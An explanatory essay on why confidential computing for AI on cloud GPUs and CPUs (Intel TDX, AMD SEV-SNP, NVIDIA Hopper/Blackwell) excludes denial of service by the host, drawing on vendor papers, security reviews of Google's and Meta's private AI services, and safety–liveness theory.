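# Denial of service by the host in confidential AI computing on cloud hardware

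## What does confidential AI execution protect, and what does the host still control?

Confidential computing runs a program on a cloud provider's machine while the hardware keeps the provider from reading or altering the program's data. Older uses of encryption protect data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program normally needs its data in readable form while it runs, and anyone who controls the machine can copy it then. Processors with confidential computing prevent this by encrypting the program's memory and blocking other software from accessing it. Companies now use these processors for AI, where both the prompts and the model can be worth protecting.

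The hardware offers much less protection against a provider that won't run the program. In denial of service by the host, the provider, or an intruder who has taken over the provider's machine, can refuse to start a customer's workload, delay it, withhold memory from it or end it before it finishes. Nearly every confidential computing design excludes this from its threat model, which states the attackers and attacks the design should withstand.

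### Basic terms

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. Integrity means that they cannot alter data or code unnoticed. Availability means that a service runs and answers when someone needs it. Confidential computing aims to provide the first two. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists NVIDIA's goals as the confidentiality and integrity of code and data, plus protection against basic physical attacks such as a probe on the wires between chips, but it does not list a guarantee of running time.

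The host is the cloud machine, the provider's software on it, and whoever controls them. The main piece of that software is the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical machine) and gives them processor time, memory and devices. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all the memory it allocates. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose code and data the hardware shields from all other software on the machine. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, so the hypervisor can start and stop it but cannot read or alter its memory.

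Customers can have reason to distrust the host even when the provider is honest. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao make this point for the Linux kernel, emphasizing the need for a small trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A hypervisor is a large program with many places to attack. When it is outside the trusted computing base, breaking into it no longer gives an attacker every customer's data.

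The customer still has to confirm remotely that the protection is on, since a host could pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one. Before sending anything secret, the customer therefore checks an attestation report, which is signed by the hardware and identifies the chip, firmware and software that are running.

### What is in use in 2026

NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models, have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell generation has it too. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, in practice one that uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

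AMD uses the name SEV for several levels of protection. According to Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP*, plain SEV encrypts memory, SEV-ES also encrypts the processor's registers, and only SEV-SNP adds protection against tampering with memory. NVIDIA accepts SEV but recommends SEV-SNP. The difference is easy to miss in product announcements. For example, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of Google Cloud machines with Blackwell GPUs and mentioned only "AMD SEV", so a customer who cares about protection against tampering would want to ask which level they get.

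Google Cloud also rents out confidential machines with Hopper GPUs and Intel TDX. It announced them as generally available in three zones in *From clicks to clusters*. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, customers cannot join confidential GPU machines into clusters, so a model has to fit on one machine.

Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are adopting confidential computing more slowly. In late 2025, Private AI Compute, Google's service for running its Gemini models on personal data, already used an AMD-based TEE for processor and TPU work (InfoQ, 2025). The TPU 8tx, which uses AMD processors as its hosts, followed in November 2026. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This protection may take a while to reach ordinary customers. TechRadar's *Google turned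 to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* noted that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

The most prominent deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple's AI requests when they are too heavy for a phone or laptop. From 2024 it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, until the company extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the Google Cloud deployment uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, specify Blackwell GPUs and add that the two companies built an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it.

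Apple goes further than the usual arrangement by including the host's operating system in the trusted computing base and subjecting it to the same public inspection as the rest. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust, the pieces of hardware on which all later checks depend, from independent vendors. The keys are held in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. Not all of these protections were in place on the first day, and Apple said the service would gradually reach the full set over the summer.

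Apple lists five core requirements for the service: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability (an attacker cannot single out one user) and verifiable transparency. None of them guarantees that the service will be available. Apple keeps complete control of the software, but the machines are in Google's data centres, so Google could presumably still switch them off.

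### The path of one prompt

If a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes on a rented machine, most of the work happens before the hospital sends the first note.

**Preparing the GPU.** The provider switches the GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU starts, its internal processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. A firewall then closes the window through which administrators can normally read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tested this firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU. Their program read the entire 16-megabyte register window in four-byte steps, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and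 1,042 fields still returned something else. NVIDIA has not published what those fields do, so the result shows that some exposure remains but does not establish a leak.

The hypervisor creates the hospital's confidential virtual machine, chooses its memory, and loads the firmware, the bootloader, the Linux kernel and the kernel's start-up options. The host could have swapped any of these, and Reshetova and Bilbao treat them all as untrusted until attestation has confirmed them.

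On an Intel machine, the hypervisor has to work through the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that the hypervisor executes a special instruction to switch the processor into the module, which carries out the request and returns control. The host picks a number to identify the new virtual machine's encryption key. The module then sets the key itself, and after that only the module and the virtual machine can read or write the memory encrypted with it, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

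The module measures the virtual machine while building it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, explains that one register holds the fingerprint of the initial configuration and firmware, and four more record what loads afterwards. On request, the module writes these values into a report. A separate quoting component checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The host may carry the signed report to the hospital, but it cannot change a fingerprint without invalidating the signature.

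**Agreeing on a session key.** NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, now contacts the GPU. The two carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret that the host can't learn even if it reads every message between them. From that secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100.

**Attesting the GPU.** The driver shares a secret with a device, but the device must still be verified as a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the right state. Each GPU carries an identity key that NVIDIA fused into the silicon at the factory. A verifier program in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates and checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any of them has been revoked. It then fetches a signed report from the GPU and compares the report's 64 measurement records with NVIDIA's published reference values.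 Programs can run on the GPU only after these checks succeed. The host controls the network that carries the online requests. It cannot forge NVIDIA's signature on the reference values, but it can delay the traffic indefinitely, which prevents the checks from finishing.

**Releasing the model's key.** The model starts out encrypted on the provider's disk. Its owner keeps the decryption key elsewhere and releases it only to a workload whose attestation has been verified. The cloud provider is not an ideal verifier, since the encryption is meant to keep the model from the provider. Lugani and Narjala describe an alternative for Confidential Space, Google's environment for pooling data between parties, in which a separate Intel service can verify the attestation before the workload receives its keys. The host stores the encrypted model and forwards the message containing the key. It can't read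 either, but it can still delete the model file or drop the message.

**Sending the prompt.** The hospital's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. Google has published software that runs in both the client's application and the model server and ties this connection to the attestation. The hospital can then be sure that it is talking to the attested workload and that only this workload can decrypt the note. The host can see the encrypted packets, including their size and timing, and can delay or drop them.

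The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data bound for the GPU and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. The cipher (AES-GCM with a 256-bit key) also attaches a tag that lets the GPU detect whether anyone altered the data on the way.

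The contents of the buffer are safe, but the host can still learn some information about them. Gu and colleagues intercepted the control commands that pass between the driver and the GPU. They found that the commands were encrypted but most of the bookkeeping data about them was not, so an observer can follow the progress of each call. Large memory transfers on this channel also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing can hint at a transfer's size.

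With a compatible processor, firmware and driver, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link itself instead of using the bounce buffer. This is faster because it avoids the extra copying. When a model needs several GPUs, Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between them, while Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

After the model writes its summary, the GPU encrypts it and sends it through the buffer to the virtual machine, which returns it to the hospital over the encrypted connection. Throughout this process, the hypervisor controls when the virtual machine's processors run. The driver needs processor time to give the GPU its next piece of work, so a host that withholds that time will soon idle the GPU too, without interfering with the GPU directly. When the hospital is finished, the system clears the GPU's state before shutting down the virtual machine.

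### The host's powers

The host did not need a key to stop the work at any point on this path. In AMD's slides on SEV-SNP, Singh writes that the "hypervisor retains control of resource allocation and scheduling". Reshetova and Bilbao give processor time, memory and network bandwidth as examples of what the host can deny at any moment. If the work uses a GPU, the host can also detach it, assign it to another virtual machine, try to load different firmware onto it, or cut its power.

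The host can give a virtual machine a false time as well as withhold the time altogether. Software that checks whether a certificate has expired may then reach the wrong result. SEV-SNP offers a partial remedy called Secure TSC, a protected counter of processor ticks (Kalra and Roth, 2022, *SEV-SNP*). The counter measures elapsed time but does not supply the date, so the virtual machine still has to get that from a source it trusts.

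| Resource | What the host decides alone | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Which software images to load; when to create, pause or destroy the virtual machine | Swap an image without changing the measurement |
| Processor time | When the virtual machine runs, and for how long | Read or set its registers |
| Memory | How much the virtual machine gets | Read or alter its private memory |
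| GPU | Which virtual machine gets it; when to detach or reset it | Read the protected GPU memory or the session keys |
| Network | Whether and when packets pass | Read prompts, answers or keys in encrypted connections |
| Disk | Whether a stored file is there, and which copy to supply | Read encrypted files |
| Clock | What time of day to report | Alter the tick counter, where Secure TSC is on |
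| Power | Whether the machine and the GPU stay on | Recover the memory keys after a shutdown |

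## Which denial-of-service attacks are excluded, and which are not?

Denial of service is any attack that keeps a system from doing its work. Confidential computing documents often exclude it in a single line that is easy to misread, because several parties can attempt it on a shared cloud machine. A customer could hog the processor until the provider loses control of its own machine, or someone on the internet could flood an AI service with junk traffic. When chip makers put denial of service out of scope, they mostly mean a third case, in which the provider stops the customer's work.

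A guest is a virtual machine as seen from the host that runs it. A tenant is a customer who shares a physical machine with other customers.

| Who harms whom | Example | Position of the hardware designs |
|---|---|---|
| A guest harms the host | A virtual machine refuses to give the processor back | Nearly all protect the host |
| A tenant harms another tenant | A customer leaves a GPU unusable for the next customer | Makers try to prevent it and patch the gaps |
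| A host harms its guest | The hypervisor never runs the virtual machine | Nearly all exclude it |
| An outsider or ordinary user overloads a service | Junk messages use up a server's memory | They leave it to the service's own software |

### What the processor makers promise

AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, divides availability into two aspects. One is the host's availability, which requires that the hypervisor keep control of the system and that no guest be able to stop it from running or make the physical machine unusable. Every version of SEV guarantees this. The hypervisor can use a hardware timer to interrupt a guest and take back the processor, whatever the guest is doing. It can also end a guest at any time, and the guest cannot prevent this.

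No version of SEV gives the guest an availability guarantee of its own, such as a minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor can always keep some or all of the guest from running.

AMD's table of threats lists denial of service against the hypervisor and against the guest in separate rows. All three levels of SEV protect the hypervisor from denial of service by a guest, such as a guest refusing to yield. None of them protects a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor, such as the hypervisor refusing to run it.

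This stayed the same even though AMD came to trust the hypervisor much less. AMD assumed for SEV and SEV-ES that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. For SEV-SNP, it assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may work together with other software and devices on the machine. AMD therefore added a good deal of protection against tampering, but it did not guarantee that a virtual machine would get time to run.

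SEV-SNP's protection against tampering relies on the guest being allowed to fail. When a virtual machine reads a page of its private memory, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an exception, the processor's signal that something has gone wrong. If the hypervisor takes a page away while the guest is using it, the processor finds that the guest no longer owns the page and raises an exception when the guest tries to read it. The guest's software may well crash. This is acceptable under AMD's rule because the hypervisor has not inserted false data and has only denied service, which it could have done anyway.

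Intel makes the same distinction. In its TDX white paper, Intel writes that guests have no privileges to deny service to the hypervisor, and that protecting a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor is not a security objective. Intel repeats the exclusion in its security specification for the Linux kernel inside a TDX guest, on the grounds that the hypervisor fully controls the guest's resources.

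*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a report on Google's joint review of TDX with Intel, notes that the host can deny resources to the TDX Module as well as to the guests. Every TDX guest on the machine depends on this trusted module, so a host that denied it resources would presumably stop all of them together.

The pattern extends beyond these two companies. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares the threat models of TDX, SEV, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and IBM's Protected Execution Facility (PEF). All four exclude denial of service on the guest. Three cover denial of service on the hypervisor, and in CCA it depends on the implementation. By contrast, the four designs differ on every integrity threat in the comparison. For example, SEV protects against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of memory, while CCA leaves this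 protection to the implementation and the documentation for TDX and PEF doesn't specify it.

### Harm between tenants

Cloud providers rent the same hardware to many customers, so they need some assurance that one customer can't deny service to another. Nertney and Mandakolathur address this for NVIDIA's GPUs. Ordinarily, a GPU can reach only the memory of the virtual machine it is assigned to, plus any addresses that the hypervisor has opened to it in the IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks devices' access to memory. TDX and SEV-SNP narrow this further, to pages that the confidential virtual machine has marked as shared. A malicious GPU therefore can't break into another customer's virtual machine and crash it, and a malicious virtual machine can't interfere with another customer's hardware.

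NVIDIA cannot vet everyone who rents a GPU from a cloud provider. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the company works with the large providers to prevent a malicious user from leaving a GPU unusable for the next customer, whether by crashing the host, locking up the connection between GPU and processor, or physically damaging the card.

The industry treats a denial of service differently when a tenant can cause it, as a flaw in Intel's processors shows. In *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) describe their four-month review of TDX 1.5. They investigated 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, one of which affects only availability.

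The flaw concerns SEAMCALL, the instruction that the hypervisor uses to call the TDX Module. Only the most privileged software should be able to use it. But when a program in an ordinary virtual machine tried to use it, the processor handed control to the hypervisor before checking the program's privileges. There was no setting to turn the instruction off. A hypervisor without TDX support would not recognise the event, and Microsoft's Hyper-V and Linux's KVM react to an unrecognised event by shutting down the virtual machine it came from.

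Any program could therefore kill the whole virtual machine it was running in. Some providers run containers (packaged programs) from different customers inside one virtual machine, so one customer could end the work of all the others with a single instruction. The same problem arose where customers had their own virtual machines nested inside a shared one.

Hania and colleagues scored the flaw at 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. They rated its impact on availability as high and its impact on confidentiality and integrity as none. The score is slightly higher than the 6.0 they gave to an attack in which the host forges an attestation report and obtains a customer's secrets, because an unprivileged program can trigger the shutdown and the effects reach beyond that program's own environment. Forging the report requires control of the hypervisor or something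 close to it.

Intel wrote a microcode patch that makes the processor check privilege first, and Microsoft changed its hypervisor to recognise the instruction. The possible victims were ordinary virtual machines, so hardware for confidential computing had created a risk for customers who might never have asked for such hardware.

If the hypervisor itself shuts down the same virtual machine, Intel has nothing to fix, even though the customer's loss is identical and only the attacker is different.

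The exclusion can also apply to attacks by another tenant. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists four types of attacker: another tenant, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. A tenant who escapes from its virtual machine may gain an administrator's privileges, and could then shut down other tenants' virtual machines just as the provider could.

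For availability, then, a customer still has to trust the hypervisor that keeps it apart from its neighbours, bugs included.

### How broadly the documents word the exclusion

Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper lists "Denial of service attacks" as out of scope, with no qualification. A few pages later, they write that only one kind of availability attack is out of scope, in which a malicious hypervisor prevents access to a confidential virtual machine, for example by removing the network connection or disconnecting the GPU's power. Taken literally, the list would also leave the host and other tenants unprotected, but the rest of the discussion says NVIDIA does protect them. The later passage is probably the better guide to what the company means.

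Reshetova and Bilbao word the exclusion more carefully for the Linux kernel. They exclude denial of service by the host against its guests from their threat model. They add the host to the kernel's existing list of attackers, which includes programs running on the machine and people attacking over a network, but they don't extend the exclusion to those other attackers.

The kernel developers still count some interference by the host as an attack. One of their two security objectives is to keep the host from gaining privileges inside the guest's kernel. The host's power to create, pause and destroy a guest must not give an attacker a way in. The timing of a signal from the host can itself be an attack if it makes the kernel do something harmful. A host that pauses a guest for an hour is therefore outside the threat model if the guest only loses that hour, but if the pause helps the host get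 into the kernel, that is a bug the developers need to fix.

Some pauses are caused by maintenance. Providers move running virtual machines to other hardware to repair or update the original machine, and TDX supports this. Much of the memory can move while the guest keeps working. The guest then stops so that the remaining state can follow, a phase the Google and Intel assessment calls the blackout. The guest does nothing special during the move and is unaware of it. A customer whose workload freezes briefly would therefore struggle to tell maintenance from the start of an attack, at least from inside the virtual machine.

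The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that includes the main hardware and software vendors, uses the broadest wording. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, puts all availability attacks out of scope, including distributed denial of service, in which an attacker floods a service from many computers at once. The Consortium explains that current hardware TEEs do not address such attacks, though software projects and service providers may offer defences.

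That advice is sensible for floods, because a cloud provider can filter traffic before it reaches the customer. It helps much less when the provider is the attacker, because the customer would be relying on the attacker for protection. The Consortium does not distinguish the two cases, so anyone who quotes its advice to explain a particular product should check which one the vendor means.

The Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. It also lists five further properties that some TEEs have, including code confidentiality and recovery from a compromised state. Neither list includes continued operation. The Consortium does warn of grey areas where vendors may disagree about what is in scope, but its examples are integrity, rollback and replay.

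ANSSI considers it obvious that an attacker who controls the host or has physical access to it can shut down a virtual machine or the whole system. The agency recommends keeping this in mind when choosing a provider, for both ordinary and confidential workloads. A customer who moves from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one loses no protection against shutdown by the provider, because the ordinary one had none.

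### AI services and the public

In public AI services, denial of service by outsiders becomes more important relative to denial of service by the host. Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run on machines owned by the company that offers the service. If the host stops the service, either the company has turned off its own product or an insider has done so against its wishes. The public can reach these services from hundreds of millions of phones, and memory encryption doesn't stop anyone from sending too many requests.

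In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report the security firm NCC Group's review of Google's service. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project. The underlying confidential computing platform, which uses SEV-SNP, was outside their scope, so they did not test what a hypervisor can do to a guest. They found four ways to deny service to users, none of which requires control of the host.

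| Weakness | How it can stop the service | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on queued messages | An attacker sends so many messages, or gets someone else to send them, that the program runs out of resources | Medium |
| No limit on attestation data | An attacker sends bogus attestation data before the two sides have agreed on keys, until memory runs out | Medium |
| Certificate quota | A malicious app on a phone makes the phone's owner look like an abuser of the service | Low |
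| Manufacturer certificates | Google revokes certificates that have leaked, and honest devices that depend on them lose access | Informational |

Both missing limits are in Oak Session, an open-source library that sets up encrypted connections and ties them to attestation. Programs at either end of a connection use the library, so in principle an attacker could exhaust the resources of a client as well as a server.

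The certificate quota comes from a privacy feature. Google wants to limit each device's use of the service without being able to link a question to a person. A phone first proves that it is genuine, using certificates that lead back to one its manufacturer built in. A Google server checks the certificates, confirms that the phone has not made too many requests, and signs a token whose contents it cannot see. The phone later shows the token to a proxy run by Cloudflare or Fastly, and the proxy forwards the phone's traffic to Google. Google can't match the token to the phone that requested it, so Google has to apply the limit earlier, when the phone presents its certificates.

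A malicious app may be able to exploit this by making the phone generate many certificate chains. The phone then appears to have made far more requests than it has, and Google may refuse further service to its owner. The weakness in the manufacturer certificates is similar because Google's own defence causes the harm. If someone steals a manufacturer's certificates and uses them in other attacks, Google has good reason to revoke them, but phones that rely on them then stop working with the service.

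In their summary, Anderson and colleagues rate the overall risk from denial of service as Low and note that the problem does not affect privacy. But in their table of findings, they rate both missing limits as Medium, the same rating they give a timing attack that could reveal which user sent a query. The summary and the table are hard to reconcile, and someone who reads only the summary will think the problems are less serious than the individual ratings suggest.

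NCC Group's scale rates denying access to a system as medium impact, the same as reading or changing some of its data. High impact is reserved for attacks that let someone read or change all the data, run code of their choice, or gain the highest privileges. An attack that took the service away from every user would apparently still be medium impact, although the final rating also considers how easy the attack is and how many people it affects.

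Google replied that it was addressing both missing limits. Its engineers were also looking into the certificate quota, which other controls may already cover.

Anderson and colleagues consider what Google could do to its own users only in terms of their data. They conclude that outsiders could get at user data only if Google as an organisation decided to allow it. The architecture seems to give the company just as much power to stop the service. Google's servers recognise each other by time-limited tokens from a central system called Borg Prime. If Borg Prime stopped issuing tokens, the servers would presumably stop accepting each other's connections once the existing tokens expired. The consultants do not list this among their findings, and they had little reason to, since the system's stated goal is privacy.

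Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) states that under SEV-SNP, the main attack still open to a malicious hypervisor is denial of service against the guest.

Meta also designed its system to fail closed, meaning that it stops when a check fails instead of continuing without protection. If someone tries to weaken the protection of user data, either the system must receive no data or the attempt must become publicly discoverable. For example, a virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they don't match. But the host supplies those reference values, so by supplying the wrong ones it could presumably keep the machine from ever starting, even though the machine was working as Meta intended.

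Another NCC Group team examined WhatsApp's message summaries, the feature for which Meta first built Private Processing. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, spent 115 person-days on it and judged it against seven assurances that Meta had specified:

- Users control whether the service gets their messages.
- Their data stays private.
- The service keeps nothing afterwards.
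- Attackers cannot single out one user.
- Nobody can use the data for another purpose.
- It is possible to constrain and analyse every component that the guarantees depend on.
- Independent researchers can verify the guarantees.

None of the seven ensures that a user who asks for a summary will get one. Bakos Lang and colleagues discuss service availability separately, in a section on limitations and opportunities.

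They made 21 findings and called three the most notable. The hypervisor could have attached extra network interfaces to a virtual machine, through which private data might leak. An attacker could have kept using an old virtual machine image with known vulnerabilities. Meta supplied the settings for one layer of encryption, which could have let it undermine users' privacy. Meta addressed all three.

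That short list does not include denial of service, which was one of the most notable findings in the Google review. The consultants were testing Meta's promises, and Meta had made none about availability, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that WhatsApp's service is harder to overload. Apple's five requirements for Private Cloud Compute don't cover availability either.

Some privacy measures in these services rely on outside companies that could interrupt the service. WhatsApp gets encryption keys for its connection through Fastly, so that Meta cannot give one user a special key. It also accepts a virtual machine image only with a recent proof signed by Cloudflare. If Cloudflare stopped signing, phones would presumably refuse to connect once the last proofs were too old, even if Meta's machines were running normally. ANSSI describes a similar dependence for customers who keep their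 decryption keys with a company other than their cloud provider. An outage at either company, or in the connection between them, takes down the whole system.

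## Why do the designs exclude denial of service by the host?

AMD, Intel and the Linux kernel developers all give roughly the same reason for the exclusion, which is that the hypervisor controls the guest's processor time and memory and so can always withhold them. This is true of current hardware, but it doesn't explain whether hardware has to work this way or whether someone chose the design. The exclusion results partly from the limits of what encryption and checks can achieve, and partly from what cloud providers are willing to buy.

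### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have had terms for this problem since the 1970s. To help prove that programs made of several processes running side by side work correctly, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For a program given correct input, never stopping with the wrong output is a safety property, while stopping at all is a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

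Lamport models a running program as a series of small steps, and at each step an arbitrary choice decides which process moves next. His safety proofs hold for any sequence of choices, even one that picks the same process every time and never runs the others. To prove liveness, he has to rule out such sequences. On a cloud machine, the hypervisor makes this choice. If the hardware protects a guest's memory, the guest's developers can hope to prove that it never gives a wrong answer, even under a malicious hypervisor. But they can prove that it finishes only by assuming that the hypervisor keeps running it, and confidential computing is based on the idea that customers shouldn't have to trust the hypervisor.

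In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the definitions exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property P as a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a point of no return. In symbols, for every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, are still outside P.
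- P is a liveness property if it is never too late. For every finite beginning α there is some continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

One of their examples of liveness is guaranteed service, where every request is eventually satisfied. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has sent its note and waited an hour for a summary. Nothing irreparable has happened, because the summary could still arrive, and the same is true after a day. The hospital can never prove from the events so far that the host has broken a promise to serve it eventually. But if a reply arrives with an invalid authentication tag, the hospital's software detects immediately that something is wrong.

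Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the hospital gets a correct summary" combines the safety property "the hospital never accepts an incorrect summary" with the liveness property "a summary eventually arrives". Confidential computing is meant to provide only the safety property. A machine that someone has switched off still satisfies it because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties.

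### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before it breaks the policy. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems and hardware work this way.

These mechanisms work under three restrictions. Their decisions depend only on the current execution, not on what else the program could have done. They have no information about future steps, so they must stop a program whose steps so far break the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. And they must reject an execution within a finite time if they reject it at all. Schneider showed that any policy enforceable under these restrictions is a safety property, so these mechanisms cannot enforce any other kind of policy.

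One of Schneider's examples resembles renting a cloud machine. Once a customer pays for a service, the policy forbids the seller from doing anything except serving that customer. A monitor can enforce this by blocking every other action, but the seller can still take the money and stop working without violating the policy. Schneider notes that the stronger policy, under which payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

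A guarantee of availability becomes a safety property if it has a deadline. For example, the host breaks the rule "No guest waits longer than ten seconds for the processor" at an identifiable moment. Schneider finds that a monitor still can't enforce a rule of this type, because the ten seconds run out even if it terminates the program. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting everything before the limit, but the waiting guest still doesn't get the processor.

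The protections in SEV-SNP and TDX have much the same limitation. They block improper requests from the hypervisor, raise an exception when a page of memory is missing, and let a recipient detect altered data. Each of these replaces a bad result with no result. Since a host denies service by preventing results, more checks of this kind will not stop it.

Confidentiality is only approximately a safety property, though. Schneider points out that information-flow policies, which restrict what an observer can infer, are not safety properties. Whether an observation reveals a secret depends on what the observer would have seen in other possible executions, which a monitor cannot access. In practice, mechanisms enforce a stricter rule that they can check, such as a ban on reading the memory. They can still miss indirect leaks, such as the differences in transfer times that Gu and colleagues measured.

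A more serious limitation is that Schneider's result covers only mechanisms that monitor a program and halt it. Hardware can also use a timer to take the processor from one program and give it to another. AMD's processors already provide such a timer so that the hypervisor can regain control from a guest that doesn't yield. Schneider's proof doesn't rule out a timer that works for the guest, and some research designs do guarantee running time, though no circuit inside the chip can ensure that the power stays on. So I think the logical argument shows that encryption and checking can't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the hypervisor must have final control over which program runs when.

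### Partners who can quit

Cryptographers encountered the same difficulty in secure multi-party computation, which doesn't rely on special hardware. Several parties exchange messages to calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. For example, a group of hospitals could count the patients they have in common without showing each other their lists.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) studied an even simpler task, in which two computers toss a coin over a network. They exchange messages for r rounds, and then each outputs a bit. The bits should normally agree, and neither computer should be able to influence the other's bit. If one computer quits partway through, the other still has to output a bit, so at each round each computer has a fallback bit that it would output if the other quit then.

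Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent because the computers have exchanged no information. If the bits are fair, they agree only half the time. By the end they must agree more often, so agreement has to increase during the protocol, and a cheater can exploit this. The cheater follows the protocol up to some round and computes its own fallback bit before sending the next message. If the bit has the desired value, the cheater continues for one more round and then quits. Otherwise, it quits at once.

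For a protocol with r rounds, Cleve averaged the bias caused by 4r + 1 quitting strategies, where bias is how far the probability of a 0 is from one half. If the honest computers agree with probability at least ½ + ε, the average is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy causes at least that much bias. If the computers always agree, ε is ½, so a cheater in a 100-round protocol can shift the probability by at least 0.5/401, or about 0.12 percentage points.

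That shift is small, and adding rounds lowers the minimum, but never fast enough to make it "negligible" by cryptographers' usual standard. The protocol Cleve could offer had a larger bias, which falls only with the square root of the number of rounds. The cheater can cause this bias without breaking a cipher or forging anything.

The result extends to larger groups. If half the processors are faulty and work together, they can bias the output of at least one of the others. Cleve notes that when fewer than half are faulty, earlier protocols were claimed to keep the bias negligible under a standard cryptographic assumption.

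Cohen and Lindell (2016) describe the general situation in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*. Fairness means that cheaters receive their output only if the honest parties do too. Guaranteed output delivery means that cheaters can't keep the honest parties from getting theirs. Without an honest majority, protocols can't always provide either. Many therefore provide only security with abort, in which a cheater may end the computation, perhaps after seeing its own output, but can't read the others' inputs or make them accept a false result.

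The customer and the host are only two parties, and the customer assumes the host may be dishonest, so the customer cannot assume an honest majority. Confidential computing offers the customer something close to security with abort. I find this comparison a fairly persuasive defence of excluding denial of service, because cryptographers made a similar concession without a commercial interest in cloud computing.

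The comparison with Cleve's result is inexact. Cleve's cheater decides when to quit by looking at its own fallback bit, whereas a host that can't read the workload has much less information to guide that decision. But the host owns the only machine on which the work can run, an advantage Cleve's cheater lacks. An honest majority would require several independent hosts.

### The 2023 debate among Linux developers

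Even if hardware could guarantee a guest's running time, cloud providers might not buy such hardware, because they rent the same machines to many customers. They have to take capacity back when a contract ends or a bill goes unpaid, move work off failing hardware, and keep each customer within the limits it paid for.

Developers from Intel, Red Hat and AMD argued about this on a public mailing list in January 2023. On 25 January, Reshetova (2023), who worked at Intel, asked in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* how the kernel community wanted to review a threat model in which the guest no longer trusts the hypervisor. She addressed the message to Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer who had been asking for this discussion.

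Kroah-Hartman called it "a very funny threat model" and asked what the guest was supposed to trust. David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat replied that the guest trusts the processor, provided that the processor can prove it is genuine. He said the guest doesn't trust that it will be able to make progress, and that it is fine for the guest to stop if something bad happens. Another developer, Jörg Rödel, wrote that crashing is the best response to a possible attack, because leaked information is a much bigger problem for the guest's owner than a crashed virtual machine.

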